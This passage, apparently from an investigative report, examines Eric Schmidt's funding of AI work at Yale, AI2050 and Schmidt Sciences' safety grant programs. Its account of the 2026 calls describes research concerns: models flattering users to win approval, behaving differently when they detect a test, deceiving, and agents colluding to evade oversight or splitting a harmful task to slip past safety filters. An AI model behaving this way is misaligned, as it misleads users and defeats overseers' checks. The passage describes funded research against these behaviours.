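In Taiwan the group asked mainly about Chinese disinformation and how the island had protected its recent election. Westad asked the faculty in the delegation to introduce themselves, and three of the four who did had worked for the US government. They were Wittenstein; Andrew Makridis, who had just retired after 38 years in government and taught a class on intelligence; and David Rank, a diplomat for about 30 years. People with such careers are likely to look at technology from the government's side, whoever pays for the trip. Schmidt would have influenced the program in this way only if he helped choose them, and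 nothing in the transcript suggests that he did. The program's rules for selecting fellows would help settle the question, but they do not appear to be public.

Wittenstein's own views partly overlap with Schmidt's. He told The Politic that understanding foreign advances in AI, and therefore China's, had to be a top priority for the United States, which should not leave itself open to "strategic surprise". He added that dangers could come from anywhere. Someone could accept this argument for watching China closely and still reject the commission's call to outspend and outpace China.

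He also described how the rivalry could reinforce itself. Microsoft tests its own AI systems for weaknesses to fix them, but an attacker could use the same findings. Each country therefore struggles to tell the other's defensive work from preparations for an attack. Wittenstein's years in intelligence are enough to explain his interest in such questions, and he was already the center's executive director when Wallach called him about the gift.

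### Work on regulation and research

Students from the program have also worked on regulation. In January 2025 Dan Kent and Delia Reyes joined a Yale team that spent several weeks surveying AI rules and drafting recommendations for Connecticut, whose legislators were preparing their own regulations. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Jackson school of global affairs* reported this under a headline about "Schmidt students", although an institute at Yale's School of Management ran the project. The work contrasts with Schmidt's remark in December 2021, the month of the gift, about waiting until something bad happens before regulating. The magazine did not print the recommendations, so it is hard to know how far the students departed from his position.

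The program's published research is much harder to find than its teaching. Yale Alumni Magazine's *School Notes*, an index of the Jackson School's news from late 2022 to spring 2026, contains only one headline that names the Schmidt Program, the one about Connecticut. The newer Blue Center appears there with an index of supply chains. Headlines are a crude measure, since scholars may publish work the program paid for without naming it in the title. But if the program has mainly produced courses, talks and trips, any influence Schmidt has at Yale would reach policy more through students who later go into government than through papers.

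The school's news for autumn 2026 says that Jackson's leaders attended a conference in Bologna where AI governance was on the agenda, and that Westad had published *The Coming Storm*. The book compares today's rivalries with those that preceded the great wars of the 20th century and warns that the risk of another such war is rising. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Jackson school of global affairs* (2026) did not credit either the conference or the book to the Schmidt Program. But Westad is a historian who led the center that houses the program, and his warning is close to what Wallach feared in 2022.

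## February 2022 onward: Schmidt funding for AI research and safety at other universities

In February 2022, two months after their gift to Yale, the Schmidts committed $125 million over five years to AI2050, a fellowship program for AI researchers. That is about eight times what they gave Yale. They have since added several rounds of grants for AI safety research, technical work on understanding, measuring and preventing harmful behavior by AI systems. Little of this money goes to studying national security.

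### AI2050

Schmidt conceived AI2050 with James Manyika, then an unpaid adviser to Schmidt Futures and now a senior vice president at Google. The two still chaired it in October 2026, as Moore and Halpern (2026) reported in *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows*. Schmidt and Manyika ask researchers to imagine that it is 2050 and AI "has turned out to be hugely beneficial to society", and to work out which problems people solved along the way. Unlike Schmidt's commission, which had asked how the United States could stay ahead, they do not mention any country in their question, though they do assume that building more AI can end well.

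According to Schmidt Futures, Schmidt said at the launch that nobody in the early days of social media expected it to disrupt elections, and that this made it more urgent to prepare for AI's unintended consequences. This is compatible with his remark two months earlier about waiting to regulate, if he wanted research to start well before regulation.

Schmidt Futures picked the first five fellows itself and planned to find later ones through nominations. According to Schmidt Sciences (2024), senior fellows qualify through their contributions to the field, while early career fellows are postdoctoral researchers or untenured professors. It is unclear who makes the final choice. But as co-chair, Schmidt is formally closer to selecting researchers here than he is known to be at Yale.

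An early career fellow in 2023 could receive up to $300,000 over two years, and a senior fellow in 2026 receives $1 million over three. The American Bazaar reported that the program had 99 fellows at 42 institutions in eight countries by late 2025. The program added 28 more in October 2026. None of the 25 fellows named in 2024 worked at a Chinese institution, but so few worked outside North America that this may mean little.

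AI2050's announced awards for 2023, 2024 and 2025 total roughly $43 million, about a third of the $125 million pledge. The 2022 and 2026 cohorts and extra money for joint projects will raise that total. Unless those sums are much larger, AI2050 will have spent well under the pledged amount when the five years end in early 2027.

Much of the work is technical. Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto, a 2024 fellow, is looking for ways to put a limit on the probability that a model will do something rare and harmful that never shows up in testing. Jacob Steinhardt, an earlier fellow, later founded Transluce, which builds tools for understanding AI systems. Schmidt Sciences also counts Daniela Rus's liquid neural networks as one of the program's successes. These networks have a brain-inspired design and can be much smaller than standard ones. Rus was already developing them when she became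 a fellow in 2022, so it is hard to tell how much the fellowship contributed.

AI2050 has also funded scholars who study AI governance or AI's effects on society. They include John Tasioulas, a legal philosopher at Oxford, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who works on AI regulation, and David Autor, an MIT economist who studies jobs. David Danks, a philosopher at the University of Virginia, will use his 2026 fellowship to study how AI changes its users' values. UVA School of Data Science's *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship* lists practical guidance for AI governance among the planned results.

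### The move to Schmidt Sciences

In 2024 the Schmidts founded Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit that brings together their funding for science, including AI, climate research and astronomy. It took over AI2050 from Schmidt Futures, which did not close at that point. *Eric Schmidt '76, Former Google CEO, Talks About the Future of AI* (Bonette, 2024) still described Schmidt Futures that November as supporting projects on "specific, finite challenges".

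According to Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's think tank SCSP now administers another Schmidt Futures program, the International Strategy Forum, a fellowship in international affairs and technology. This places the fellowship with a think tank committed to the competition view, while AI2050 went to a science funder.

### The safety grants of 2025

Schmidt Sciences announced its first large round of safety grants in February 2025, giving $10 million to 27 projects, or about $370,000 each on average. The researchers were to develop practical methods for testing large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to make the models less likely to cause harm, make errors or be misused. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) names grantees with different views of AI's dangers, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who warns that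 it could be catastrophic, and Arvind Narayanan, whose book *AI Snake Oil* argues that people oversell much of it.

The program had close ties to the AI industry and to Schmidt's associates. OpenAI gave the researchers access to its models, and one grantee, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, sat on OpenAI's board. The Center for AI Safety, whose director co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Schmidt, supplied computing power. University researchers often cannot afford to test the most capable models without such help, but accepting it makes them partly dependent on the companies whose products they examine.

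Aylin Caliskan, co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, received $300,000 from Schmidt Sciences to study whether, when and why language models engage in motivated reasoning, as people do when they argue toward a conclusion they already favor. She also aims to make the models' reasoning more accurate. The lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) announced the grant in April 2026, so it is early to expect results.

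Schmidt Sciences has also contributed to funds it does not control. In July 2025 it joined the Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. Alignment means making AI systems act as people intend. The partners, including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Canada's AI safety institute, planned to spend up to $20 million, in grants of up to $1.3 million, according to Schmidt Sciences (2025). By the time the institute named its first 60 grantees, new partners including OpenAI and Microsoft had brought the total to £27 million, according to UK AISI. Schmidt Sciences' share does not appear to be public.

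An expert board guides the project's strategy. Two of its four announced members, Bengio and Kolter, had received Schmidt money for their own safety research, but Schmidt Sciences has no known power over individual grants. Schmidt Sciences was also one of several philanthropic backers of the AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

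### The 2026 calls for proposals

Schmidt Sciences invited proposals for three safety programs in 2026. It ran the third with Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British government research agency. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) puts the joint budget at up to $10 million.

| Program | Size of each grant | Subject | Policy research |
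|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and more | Why AI systems go wrong, and how to test, correct and oversee them | Not eligible |
| Deceptive behavior | $300,000 to $1 million | Detecting and reducing deception by looking inside a model | No lobbying; studies of social effects must also analyze how a model reasons |
| Many interacting agents | Up to $300,000, or $300,000 to $1 million | Risks from large numbers of AI agents run by different people | Eligible only with a technical component |

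Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* sets out three research aims for the trustworthy AI program. One is to understand and predict misalignment, in which a system's behavior departs from what its makers intended. For example, a model trained to be helpful may learn to seek the user's approval instead. The two goals usually produce the same answers unless a user wants to hear something false, so ordinary tests can miss the difference.

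Schmidt Sciences also aims to develop tests that predict how a model will behave in real use, even if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. It also wants remedies that change what a model has learned, because training that changes only its outputs may fail in an unfamiliar situation.

The remaining aim is to oversee AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. One proposed method has two models debate a question in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's mistakes. Schmidt Sciences wants experiments that show when such methods work and when they fail. This aim also covers groups of AI systems, which might learn to evade oversight together.

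In the deception program, researchers look for contradictions between a model's output and what it internally represents as true. Schmidt Sciences wants their tools to outperform methods that have no access to the model's inner workings. It described the program as a pilot that could lead to a much larger investment.

The joint program with Google DeepMind is based on the concern that AI agents that are safe individually may be dangerous together. For instance, several agents could divide a harmful task into innocent-looking parts so that no single agent's safety filter catches it. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* prioritizes realistic test environments where researchers can study such behavior and compare methods for stopping it.

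Schmidt Sciences' staff and outside reviewers judge proposals for the trustworthy AI and deception programs, and applicants were due to hear the results by the end of summer 2026. The latest news on its home page, *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations*, includes the new AI2050 fellows (October 1) and $10 million for research on AI and the humanities (October 14), but no awards from the three safety programs. The page carries only selected news, so Schmidt Sciences may already have funded the winners.

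### The exclusion of policy research

Schmidt Sciences lists "Policy and AI governance" among the subjects it will not consider for trustworthy AI grants. *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) defines ineligible "policy-adjacent work" more narrowly, as research focused on "advocating for specific policy or legislation". A neutral study of whether export controls slow down Chinese AI companies would not be advocacy, but it would still be ineligible under the main rules because it is policy research.

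The same pattern appears in Schmidt Sciences' humanities program, where one call ruled out "ethics, policy, and governance research" on AI. Schmidt Sciences said in the call, however, that these subjects were important and that it might fund them later.

Such rules are common for ordinary reasons. Technical reviewers may be poor judges of a paper on arms control, and many American charities avoid anything that could look like lobbying. Schmidt Sciences also excluded projects devoted entirely to interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, but it directed those applicants to its separate interpretability program, while giving policy researchers no such alternative.

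The joint program on AI agents also does not fund technical work to reduce disparities in who can deploy capable agents, an exclusion relevant to Wallach's worry about the power of technology companies. The organizers class this work as "agentic inequality and power concentration", which they call a related but distinct agenda. Google would have a commercial reason to prefer other subjects, but nothing indicates which partner proposed the exclusion or why.

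Schmidt Sciences also keeps some control after choosing a project. It funds multi-year research through one-year gifts, which it renews if the team makes progress toward the goals in its proposal. A professor with students to pay has good reason to keep such a funder satisfied. This matters less for research on detecting deception in a model than it would for research on American policy toward China, on which Eric Schmidt has well-known views.

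### Princeton, MIT, Columbia and Imperial

Most of Schmidt's ties to other universities differ from his tie to Yale. At Princeton, where he studied and served as a trustee from 2007 to 2010, the Schmidts are paying to rebuild and expand Guyot Hall as the home of the computer science department. It will reopen in 2029 as Eric and Wendy Schmidt Hall, according to Bonette, who does not give the sum. The gift favors computer science over other departments, but it does not commit the department's professors to any view of China.

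Schmidt is a Visiting Innovation Fellow at MIT and has sat on several advisory bodies there, including the council of the Schwarzman College of Computing. These posts are not gifts. The college's founding dean, Daniel Huttenlocher, is one of his co-authors. Five MIT professors became AI2050 fellows in 2026, but a university with so many AI researchers would probably do well in any such competition.

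Columbia made Schmidt a Carnegie Distinguished Fellow at its Institute of Global Politics. The fellowship is closer in subject to Yale's program, since he led a student workshop on AI and national security at Columbia in March 2024. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Discusses AI and Its Impacts* (Noel, 2024) reports that he told the students regulation was unlikely to keep up with AI, but that he also wanted more regulatory action against deepfakes. The fellowship gives him an audience but no say in what Columbia's researchers study.

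Schmidt Futures has also supported research fellowships at Imperial College London for scientists who use AI in their own fields. Imperial's *AI in Science Remit* excludes the social sciences and humanities, apart from epidemiology. Among these universities, only Yale has a documented Schmidt-funded program devoted to AI and national security.

### Is Schmidt's giving wider than the competition view?

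The safety grants are good evidence that Eric Schmidt cares about more than keeping the United States ahead in AI. Schmidt Sciences accepts applicants from around the world, subject to sanctions law, and says it wants to "break down artificial walls" to international collaboration. If its grantees publish a reliable way to detect deceptive models, a Chinese laboratory could use it as easily as an American one.

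But safety research does not conflict with the competition view either. A government racing to build more capable AI also needs systems that follow instructions, perhaps more urgently if it plans to put them in weapons. A researcher can spend three years on Schmidt funding learning how to detect deception by AI systems without asking whether the race is wise. That question belongs to policy research, which Schmidt Sciences' largest safety grants exclude.

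SCSP does policy research full time and starts from the position that America must win. It probably spent more in 2022 alone than Schmidt Sciences gave all 27 projects in its first round of safety grants. The Schmidts have also funded some work on governance outside SCSP and Yale through AI2050, but Danks's project on human values and Autor's on jobs don't test the case for competing with China.

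The Schmidts may not have planned this division. Scientists run the science programs, former national security officials run the think tank, and each group funds or produces what it knows. Researchers who doubt the competition view can also look for money elsewhere. Within the Schmidts' own giving, however, they have fewer places to apply than researchers who want to make AI safer, and there is no AI policy institute comparable to SCSP that shares their doubts.
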